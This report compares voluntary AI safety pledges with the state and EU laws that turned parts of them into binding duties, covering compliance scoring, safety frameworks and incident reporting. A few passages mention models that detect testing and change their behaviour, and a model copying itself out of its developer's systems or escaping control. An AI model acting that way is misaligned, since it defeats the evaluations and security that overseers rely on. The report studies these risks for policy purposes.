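# Turning AI Developers' Voluntary Safety Commitments into Law: A Comparison of National Rules

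## What AI developers have promised and what makes a promise binding

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises by companies about how they will develop and release their AI models. Since 2023, the developers of the most capable models have promised governments that they will test those models for dangerous abilities, share what they learn about the risks and, less often, report incidents. The European Union, South Korea and several US states have since passed laws that address some of the same practices. Other governments have used only guidance and agreements.

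A developer that breaks a voluntary commitment, or pledge, faces no legal penalty. A binding duty is a legal obligation, and a court or regulator can punish its breach. Quasi-binding arrangements fall between the two. Nobody can enforce them directly, but a company that refuses faces practical consequences, such as closer scrutiny, lost access or a heavier burden of proof.

### Frontier models, training compute and safety frameworks

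A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently do a wide range of tasks, from drafting letters to writing software. The term comes from EU law and covers the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day.

Rules for frontier models are hard to draft because the frontier keeps moving. The first large pledge, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company whose best model was less powerful than GPT-4 had therefore promised little about that model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that when eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the threshold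 to each company's own most advanced model.

Most laws instead set a threshold for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The EU's heaviest duties begin at 10^25 operations. The frontier AI laws of California and New York begin at 10^26, ten times as much, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Compute is fairly easy to count, but it is only a rough stand-in for what a model can do.

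A safety framework is a developer's written account of which severe risks it tests for, what results would trigger safeguards, and what the safeguards are. Several companies began publishing such documents in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models.

Most frameworks are built around what Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call an if-then commitment. For example, if tests show that a model can meaningfully help a novice to make and use a biological weapon, then the developer tightens security, restricts deployment and monitors use in real time. The frameworks differ more than they appear to. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues tabulated, a "critical" rating means that Meta stops development, OpenAI halts it until safeguards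 reach a set standard, and Microsoft carries out further review and mitigation. These differences also matter outside the companies, because lawmakers now use the frameworks as a source and point of reference, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

### The White House commitments, July 2023

Seven companies made the original promise: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The text has eight commitments, and several concern other matters, such as watermarks for AI-generated images and research on climate change and cancer.

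The companies promised that their own staff and outsiders would red-team models, which means deliberately trying to make them do harm. The promise covers all major public releases of models within scope. The areas listed for attention are biological, chemical and radiological risks; cyberattacks; a model's use of tools, including control of physical systems; self-replication; and societal risks such as bias. The commitments attach no consequence to the findings, so a company that finds something alarming and releases the model anyway has still kept this promise.

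The companies promised to "work toward" sharing information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. They made a concrete promise to set up or join a forum for shared standards, but agreed to engage with governments "as appropriate". They made a firmer promise to the public, which is to publish a report with every significant new release within scope. The report includes the safety evaluations the company ran and the results of adversarial testing, though the company may withhold dangerous-capability findings that would be irresponsible to disclose.

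There is no clause on incident reporting. The closest is a promise to offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who find weaknesses, but this involves outsiders reporting to the company rather than the company reporting to a government.

The White House presented the commitments as a stopgap. The companies intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the document describes them as "only a first step" toward binding obligations.

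### The Hiroshima code, October 2023

Three months later the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies that works with the EU, issued the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. Governments wrote this guidance, and organisations, including universities and civil society groups, may endorse it. Most of its eleven "actions" are worded with "should" or "are encouraged to".

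The code's action on testing goes somewhat further than the White House text. Organisations should combine internal tests with independent external ones at several points in a model's life, particularly before release, and should mitigate the risks they find. The list of risks is almost the same as the American one, but adds threats to democratic values and the chance that one event sets off a chain reaction affecting a whole city. Organisations should attend to these risks "as appropriate", a phrase used throughout the code that lets each organisation judge when an action applies to it.

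The code also contains the only passage in the three pledges about reporting incidents to others. Under action 4, organisations "work towards responsible information sharing and reporting of incidents" among developers, governments, civil society and academia. The passage doesn't define an incident, set a deadline or name an authority to receive the report, so laws have since had to do all three. The wording on public reporting is again firmer. Organisations should publish a transparency report for each significant new release, with details of the evaluations and the red-teaming results.

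### The Seoul commitments, May 2024

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at the second in a series of international AI summits. Sixteen companies signed. They came from a wider range of countries than the companies on the US government's list, and included Zhipu.ai from China, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Mistral AI from France. Four more companies have joined since.

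The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), describes the commitments as building on the White House and Hiroshima texts. The full text is available in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). One long sentence near the beginning restates all eight White House commitments in shortened form, including the one "to work toward information sharing".

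The new provisions concern severe risks and tie testing to a decision about whether to proceed with a model. Each company promises to set thresholds, the levels of risk it would consider intolerable without adequate safeguards. It promises to assess how close its models come to those thresholds before release, and "as appropriate" before and during training, and to explain how it will keep risks below them. If it cannot do so, it promises not to develop or deploy the model at all. The White House text had no such consequence, though each company chooses its own thresholds, with input from its home government where appropriate.

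Companies also promised to be open about how they carry this out, except where openness would increase risk or expose commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They would share more detailed information with "trusted actors", including their home governments, again as appropriate. Like the White House text, this one does not cover incident reporting.

| Pledge | Testing | Information sharing | Incident reporting |
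|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Fairly precise on what to test and when; no consequence for a bad result | Vague toward governments; firmer on public reports at release | None |
| Hiroshima code, October 2023 | Fairly precise on method and timing; each organisation judges which risks apply | Vague toward governments; firmer on public reports at release | Present but vague: no definition, deadline or recipient |
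| Seoul, May 2024 | Most precise: thresholds, tests against them, no release above them; each company sets its own | Exact on publishing a safety framework; vague toward governments | None |

The wording of a promise affects how easily anyone can tell whether it has been broken. The White House signatories promised to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments". It is hard to imagine what would break this promise, since a company that has attended one meeting of an industry forum has arguably worked toward sharing. The Seoul signatories promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks by the upcoming AI Summit in France". That summit took place in February 2025, and from then on anyone could check whether a company had published its framework.

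The White House commitments contained no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough, so Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators of their own to score the signatories. They found that performance was very uneven. They recommend that future pledges specify both the goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. The Seoul clause on frameworks does this for a document's existence and date, but much less for the quality of its contents. The signatories also kept the right to change their approach as long as they explained the change in public.

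### A scale of legal force

No court can enforce any of these pledges as such, however exact the wording, and they do not bind the governments that arranged them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) tabulates the main international AI instruments by legal force, and of these only the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is binding. The convention is a treaty between states and leaves each party a choice about how to treat the private sector.

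National governments' arrangements for AI developers fall roughly into five steps, from weakest to strongest: a promise alone, a promise with public reporting, a code that developers can follow to show compliance, a condition of access or contract, and a statutory duty with penalties.

The White House commitments of 2023 are a **bare promise**. A company that breaks one risks only its reputation, and it can rewrite its own policies whenever it likes. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) also criticizes such promises because competition pushes other laboratories to follow when one lowers its standards, and because no outside body takes over when a company's internal safety governance fails. Wang and colleagues add that signing can create an illusion of action when a company has changed nothing. Canada's voluntary code for generative AI, the pledges of 17 Chinese companies in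 December 2024, and the accord of September 2026 between President Trump and AI executives are also bare promises. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

The Hiroshima code moved up to a **promise with public reporting** in February 2025, when the G7 process gained a common reporting framework. Bengio and colleagues count at least 20 developers that have since published reports on how they identify and manage risks. Filing remains voluntary, and developers face no penalty for giving thin answers. But outsiders can now compare a company's report with those of other companies and with what the company later does.

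A **code that serves as proof of compliance** is tied to an existing legal duty. The EU's AI Act places broadly worded duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 sets out in detail how a company can meet them. Signing is optional, but a company that does not sign must still show some other way that it meets the duties. This burden makes the code quasi-binding. Under the code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), even adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) draws a stricter line between codes and mere promises, leaving out voluntary codes unless following one creates a formal presumption that the company has met a legal obligation already in force.

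A **condition of access or contract** ties the promise to something the company wants. The nearest example is in the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, evaluate their models before release. The example is imperfect because these agreements are formally voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 encourages developers to give the government early access but does not require it, and it disclaims any licensing regime, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Ten days later, CSIS reports, the government issued an export-control directive that blocked people without US citizenship from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Whatever its grounds, the directive showed that Washington can cut a developer off from a large part of its market, which may make it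 hard for a company to decline an invitation to share its next model early. The order of the steps is also only rough, because losing foreign customers could easily cost a company more than a fine.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (S.B. 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. They must normally report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can sue violators for civil penalties. The duty to publish a framework closely resembles what the Seoul signatories had promised 16 months earlier. The main change is that a company can now be penalized for not publishing one.

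Making a promise more binding does not by itself make it clearer. The AI Act itself requires frontier developers to evaluate models, assess and mitigate risks, report incidents and keep models secure. These duties are legally binding, but CSIS describes them as broadly worded and without detail on specific measures, which is why the EU needed a code. The Seoul deadline for safety frameworks had no legal force, yet anyone could check whether developers had met it.

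## Checking whether voluntary promises are kept

Before a government turns a pledge into law, it needs to know whether companies already keep it. The White House set up no way to monitor the commitments AI companies made to it in 2023. Researchers and nonprofits have done most of the checking since, mainly by reading what companies publish.

### Scoring the White House commitments

The most thorough check is by Wang and colleagues, who scored all 16 signatories. They took the wording of their 30 indicators from the commitments, with two to seven indicators for each. They looked for evidence in documents each company had published by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports and the "system cards" that accompany new models. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A company got one point for an indicator if its documents showed that it had met it, and zero otherwise.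 Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

The White House text, for example, asks for internal red-teaming "in areas including misuse, societal risks, and national security concerns". The researchers gave a point to companies that distinguished their internal exercises from external ones and showed that the internal ones covered at least those three areas. Salesforce had reported 19 internal exercises, but nothing it published showed that they covered the three areas, so it scored zero. OpenAI scored one because the system card for its o1 model describes internal red-teaming in all three. Each point adds 3.3 percentage points to a company's total, so if Salesforce did test in those areas, a few more sentences of documentation would have raised its score from 50.0% to 53.3%.

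The average score across the companies was 53.3% and the median was 50.0%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest with 13.3%.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69.0% on average, and the eight that signed that September scored 44.6%. The first group had slightly longer to publish evidence, but both had more than 15 months. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, matches the scores more closely than the date of signing does. Its six members, all of which signed in July 2023, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Signing early seems to make little difference by itself, since Inflection,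 the only July signatory outside the forum, scored 36.7%, which is below the September group's average.

The companies scored highest on marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can trace their origin, averaging 92.2%. That average is inflated because half of the companies make no models that generate audio or images and received the points by default. The eight that do make them averaged about 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

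The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy and run. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. They differ because the researchers gave Palantir full marks, as they did not consider it a frontier developer, and scoring it zero produces the lower figure. The second-lowest score was 34.4%, for rewarding outsiders who find weaknesses.

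The averages for whole commitments hide large differences between the promises inside them. These are the indicators closest to the duties that lawmakers have since written:

| Promise | Signatories with public evidence of keeping it (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for shared safety standards | 16 |
| State which uses are inappropriate | 15 |
| Share non-public risk information with other companies | 9 |
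| Run external red-teaming | 8 |
| Run internal red-teaming in the three named areas | 7 |
| Publish safety evaluations for severe risks | 5 |
| Publish the results of adversarial testing | 5 |
| Red-team for every risk on the White House list | 2 |
| Share non-public risk information with government | 2 |

All 16 companies got the point for joining a forum because they belonged to the same consortium, run by the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI and Anthropic also shared information with government. Each had signed a separate agreement giving the institute access to its models. The researchers found no evidence that the other 14 companies had shared information with government, though they had promised to "work toward" it.

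### How much the scores depend on disclosure

The main objection to this study is that it scores what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. Wang and colleagues accept that a company may have kept a promise without publishing evidence. Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting requires companies to publish anything about their conduct. Salesforce, which ran 19 exercises, scored zero, as did Palantir, for which the researchers found no evidence of internal red-teaming.

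The objection that companies may keep their promises without disclosing it does not apply to public reporting, because there they promised to publish. Only five companies published safety evaluations for severe risks. The objection is much stronger for the security of model weights, since a detailed account of a company's defenses could help a thief. Companies may also lack the authority to reveal what they have told a government. But excluding the three indicators on weight security and the two on sharing information with companies and governments raises the average only from 53.3% to 58.5%.

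Some errors also favor the companies. The researchers took published statements at face value and gave points by default where a promise did not fit a company's business. Leaving out the four indicators on marking audio and images, where this happened most, lowers the average to 47.4%. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. So the overall result, that the public record supports roughly half of what the companies promised, holds up fairly well against the objection. Individual companies' scores are less reliable, and a zero does not prove that a company broke its promise.

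An earlier check used a different method and found a similar pattern. On the first anniversary of the commitments, *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done, which gave them a chance to describe unpublished work. Six replied. Wang and colleagues report that the magazine found evidence of red-teaming and watermarking, but less evidence of information sharing and public reporting.

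Neither check shows whether the pledges changed what the companies did. Nobody scored the companies before July 2023, so they may have earned some of their points for things they would have done anyway.

Fuller disclosure would not solve the problem of models that behave differently when tested. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, recent models can detect testing and change their behavior, and access to their weights and training logs does not settle the matter. A developer could honestly publish every test result and still mislead its readers, whether a law or a voluntary pledge called for the disclosure.

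### Tracking the Seoul commitments

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easier to check. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the 16 original signatories just after the deadline of 10 February 2025. Ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Six received an F, and Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-.

In early 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed all 20 companies that had signed by then. Twelve had published a framework, although xAI's was a draft, and six had published nothing. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. That November, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) still counted eight signatories without a framework, including all three Chinese ones. METR listed the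 same twelve companies in December, so the others had not caught up after the deadline passed without a penalty.

Twelve out of 20 is a respectable rate for a promise with no legal force, but the contents of the documents are much weaker. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the nonprofit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. SaferAI acknowledges that its standard is demanding for a young industry, but a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. Much of the shortfall therefore isn't due to technical limits.

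More seriously for lawmakers, the wording often makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its word. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final decision. A law that simply made such a document enforceable would have the same gaps.

### The 2026 AI Safety Index and the retreat from pause pledges

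The most recent broad assessment is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on nine companies, using 37 indicators, and seven outside experts graded the companies. On a scale where a C is worth 2.0 and a B is worth 3.0, Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01). Meta scored 1.32, Z.ai 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

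In December, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the previous edition, which covered eight companies. The highest grade in both editions was a C+. Meta has since risen from a D to a D+, while xAI and DeepSeek have fallen from a D to an F.

These grades do not measure whether companies kept their promises. The experts judged companies against their own view of good practice, with no fixed weights for the indicators. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, which none of the government pledges mentions. The institute also says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful.

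The reviewers found that five of the nine companies had published safety frameworks. Two of the other four, Mistral and Z.ai (which signed as Zhipu.ai), had promised at Seoul to do so. The reviewers also found almost no truly independent review of companies' safety evaluations, even among the leaders. Only OpenAI disclosed how its external testing related to internal use of the model. It said the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use.

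The Seoul commitments include a promise not to proceed with a model that is too risky. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped related pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic replaced its commitment with one to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework now allows it to adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the voluntary system as eroding before governments have a durable alternative.

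It is not clear that any of these companies has broken the Seoul commitments, which let signatories change their approach if they explain the change. Revisions are also routine. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Many of these changes may be improvements. But a company that can rewrite a promise before it becomes hard to keep can have a perfect record of compliance, and that record would be little evidence of how the company will behave when a model turns out to be dangerous.

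### The case for leaving promises voluntary

Companies mostly keep promises that are inexpensive and easy to see, especially when keeping them helps sell the product. Every signatory of the White House commitments described what its model could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Companies do worse when a promise requires expensive testing or exposes weaknesses to outsiders. Keeping a promise to stop development could give a competitor the lead, and the leading companies have been rewriting that promise.

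There is a reasonable case for not turning well-kept promises into law. Wang and colleagues note that voluntary measures let companies try different methods, pursue aims other than reducing their legal risk, and use one approach in several countries. A law requiring what everyone already does would add paperwork and might lock in methods that soon go out of date. This argument seems right for reports on a model's capabilities.

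The argument that voluntary compliance makes a law unnecessary is much less convincing for safety frameworks. A high rate of compliance is not very reassuring if the companies without frameworks most need watching, and Mistral, which has none, received the lowest score in the 2026 index. If the leading developers already publish frameworks, a duty to publish one also places little burden on them. The pause pledges show how competition can weaken a promise that companies once made without conditions. A law that also binds competitors would remove part of that pressure, at least within one country's market.

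The Future of Life Institute notes that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the EU approached. Good compliance in 2026 may therefore be partly a response to these laws, in which case it would not show that the laws are unnecessary.

A government could also leave the promises voluntary but require companies to report on them. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did about each part. Making that report compulsory would resolve much of the uncertainty about disclosure, though someone would still have to check that it was true.

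This evidence does not settle whether companies would report incidents voluntarily, because the White House and Seoul trackers had no clear promise to do so that they could score. The case for a legal duty to report incidents rests on the lack of such a promise and the likelihood that companies will be reluctant to report their own failures.

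## Binding developers to their own safety frameworks or to a code: US states and the European Union

A government that wants to make safety frameworks compulsory has to decide who writes the rules in them. California, New York and Illinois require each large developer to write its own framework and can penalize it for not following what it wrote. The European Union instead sets broad duties in the AI Act and relies on a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, for the detail.

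### California's first attempt, SB 1047

California first tried a stricter law. State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow a safety protocol. Regardless of their protocol, developers would have been barred from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and they would have needed a way to shut a model down completely. CSIS describes this "kill switch" as one of the bill's most controversial provisions, and notes that the bill also placed obligations on auditors and on companies that supply computing power.

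Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, after strong opposition from industry. In his veto message, he objected that the bill selected models by their size and training cost, regardless of how people used them. It would have imposed strict standards on large models doing routine work while leaving out small, specialized models that could be just as dangerous. He argued that this might give the public a false sense of security.

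SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, also selects models by the computing used to train them, so that reason does not fully explain why he signed it. The bigger change was in how much covered companies must do.

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a policy for frontier models. Their June 2025 report emphasized transparency and proposed that independent experts test models. Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out the report's recommendations, and an analysis for the California State Assembly called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor". In July 2025, according to CSIS, legislators added a requirement to hire an outside evaluator, but they removed it from the final text.

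SB 53 kept the written safety document, incident reporting to the state, whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. It dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, the shutdown requirement, the duties on computing suppliers and the compulsory audits. CSIS finds the same pattern across the US states, where the strictest proposals have failed and bills that mirror what the industry already does have become law.

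### How SB 53 makes a company's framework enforceable

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The legislature gives its reasons for the law at the start of the text (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It says the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but some did not report consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

The main duty applies to "large frontier developers", companies above certain limits on training compute and revenue. Each must write a framework describing how it approaches ten topics. These include the thresholds it uses to spot dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, its security for model weights, and the risks from models used only internally. The company must publish the framework on its website, but it may redact trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger security.

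It must then "implement" and "comply with" what it has published. If it does not, the state's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law also makes it harder for a company to hide that it is ignoring its framework, by requiring it to publish a summary of the risk assessments it carried out under the framework with each new frontier model. The company also may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

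Suppose a company's framework promises that outside experts will test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. Before 2026, skipping the test would have broken a voluntary promise. Now the attorney general can sue the company for skipping it, even though SB 53 doesn't itself require outside testing. The duty comes from the company's own framework, so a competitor that made no similar promise doesn't have it.

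### From a Seoul commitment to a California statute

The ten topics resemble the Seoul commitments of 2024, though the wording on thresholds changed when it was written into law. Under Commitment II of the Seoul text, as archived by AGORA, companies set "thresholds at which severe risks posed by a model or system" would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. The second topic in SB 53 is how a company defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to tell whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk".

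The Seoul text does not define a severe risk, but California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three causes: expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. A court can apply this definition, but it leaves out many harms that a Seoul signatory might have called severe.

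In other ways the statute requires less. A Seoul threshold marks the point where a risk becomes intolerable, while a California threshold only marks the point where a model becomes capable enough to be dangerous. A company could pass the California threshold, add safeguards and continue. SB 53 also does not require companies to explain how they chose their thresholds or to give specific examples of intolerable situations, both of which the Seoul signatories agreed to do.

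SB 53's largest omission is Seoul's commitment IV, the promise not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. The closest provision requires a company to describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy". The company must have a process for deciding, but the decision remains its own. If its framework rules out release above a threshold, SB 53 makes that rule binding; otherwise, the Seoul promise remains voluntary.

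### New York and Illinois

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and two have followed it closely. New York's legislature had already passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version barred companies from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment replaced the original text with one modeled on California's, without the ban.

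The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same ten topics as SB 53, but it requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, suggests that the difference between "approaches" and "handles" may have no practical effect, or may indicate that New York expects more about actual operations. METR reads the New York law as requiring more detailed frameworks. METR's reading seems better, because the California clause does not include the words "in detail" or an equivalent, and those words ought to mean something.

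New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can adopt rules to implement the act. The office could probably use those rules to specify how much detail is enough, and it may also consider requiring companies to send it their frameworks. California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature.

Illinois went further by requiring independent audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, describes the law as part of a "state-driven national standard".

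The auditor can see unredacted documents. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied and explains any material departures. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The audit could reveal broken promises that outsiders could not see. But as METR points out, it checks whether the company followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe. A company that followed a weak framework could therefore be found compliant.

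### Companies that write, and rewrite, their own rules

The best case for letting companies write their own rules is that they know more than legislators do about how to test and control their models. *Trust but Verify*, a report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that AI changes so quickly that an early law may entrench ineffective methods, but that a late one may leave society exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims. Companies can improve their methods without waiting for a change in the law, and the disclosures give legislators better evidence for the next one.

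Ziosi also describes this law as a first step. California still has to build up its capacity to evaluate models and settle how detailed the frameworks should be. The level of detail matters a great deal because a company can breach only the rules it has written. SaferAI found phrases such as "may consider" in many frameworks, and a company that has promised only to consider pausing can comply by considering a pause and then continuing. Gluck notes that neither California nor New York explicitly requires any specific test.

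Making a safety framework enforceable can encourage companies to promise less. A company with an ambitious framework takes on more legal risk than one with a vague framework, even though it may well be safer, so its lawyers have a reason to change "will" to "may". The states partly counter this by requiring every framework to address all ten topics, and reviewers can embarrass a company that writes little about them. But the laws do not set a minimum standard for the safeguards themselves.

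A company can also change its framework later. California, New York and Illinois all require the company to review its framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The Seoul signatories had already agreed to explain changes publicly, so the states have mainly added a deadline and a penalty for missing it. The company doesn't need permission to make a change, and it doesn't have to show that the new version is as strict as the old one.

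It is unclear whether a company may legally act on a change to its framework before publishing it. Suppose a framework rules out releasing any model that reaches a certain threshold, and the company's newest model reaches it. The company might drop the rule on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the new framework up to 30 days after the change. Because the company must comply with a framework that it has published, a court might hold it to the old version until the new one appears. But the 30-day period suggests that a change can take effect before the company publishes it.

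A company that did this would still have to publish a summary of its risk assessment results when it released the model, and later publish its reason for dropping the rule. The framework must also describe how the company updates it, including any criteria that trigger an update. A company that set strict conditions for revision would therefore have to follow them, at least until it changed those conditions.

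In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its older policy as a voluntary document. In 2026, after SB 53 took effect, it weakened the older policy's pledge to pause, so the company was not simply rewriting a legal duty.

Keeping two documents lets a company try out an ambitious practice without making every detail legally binding. It also means that the promises that attract the most public attention may not be the ones that California can enforce. The voluntary document is still subject to some legal limits, because SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them. That prohibition would cover a company that secretly ignored its voluntary policy while claiming to follow it, but not one that openly weakened the policy.

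### The AI Act's broad duties and the code that fills them in

The EU was already negotiating its AI Act when ChatGPT appeared, and according to CSIS, it scrambled in 2023 to address generative models. The 2024 act has two layers of rules for general-purpose models. Article 53 sets documentation and copyright rules for providers generally. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", the EU's term for risks from the most advanced models. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

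Article 55 contains the act's broadly worded duties on testing, risk, incidents and security. On security, it calls for an "adequate level" of protection. The code of practice sets out a procedure for this. According to METR, companies that sign must define which kinds of attacker they will keep out, including at least insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state. The code counts a model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems as an insider.

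The duty to assess and mitigate risks works the same way. Under the code, a signatory must write a safety framework that covers how it will assess risks, how it will decide whether they are acceptable, and who in the company is responsible. The signatory shares this framework with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Before it puts a model on the EU market, it must also send the office a report explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable.

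The code's safety chapter commits signatories to go ahead with a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. This commitment is close to the Seoul promise that SB 53 left out. Each company still defines what counts as acceptable, but it must include that definition in its framework and defend it to a regulator.

A code can be much more specific than a statute and easier to change. It also gives companies a common set of instructions, which should help the AI Office compare the companies and notice when one does less than the others.

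### What signing gains and what Meta must show instead

The code has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53, and the one on safety and security corresponds to Article 55. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

Signing the code simplifies a company's relationship with its regulator. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and signatories benefit from greater trust because they are open about their methods. The Commission also promised that it would initially treat signatories that had not yet carried out every measure as acting in good faith.

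The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that had signed the code by September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller developers, such as Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. The safety chapter is optional for a company that has no model with systemic risk and does not plan to build one, so a small company may have signed the code without following that chapter.

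xAI has signed only the safety chapter. When it announced the decision, it stated that it "supports AI safety", as The Standard's *Musk’s xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* reported. It therefore has to show in some other way that it meets the act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta has signed nothing. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are also missing from the list.

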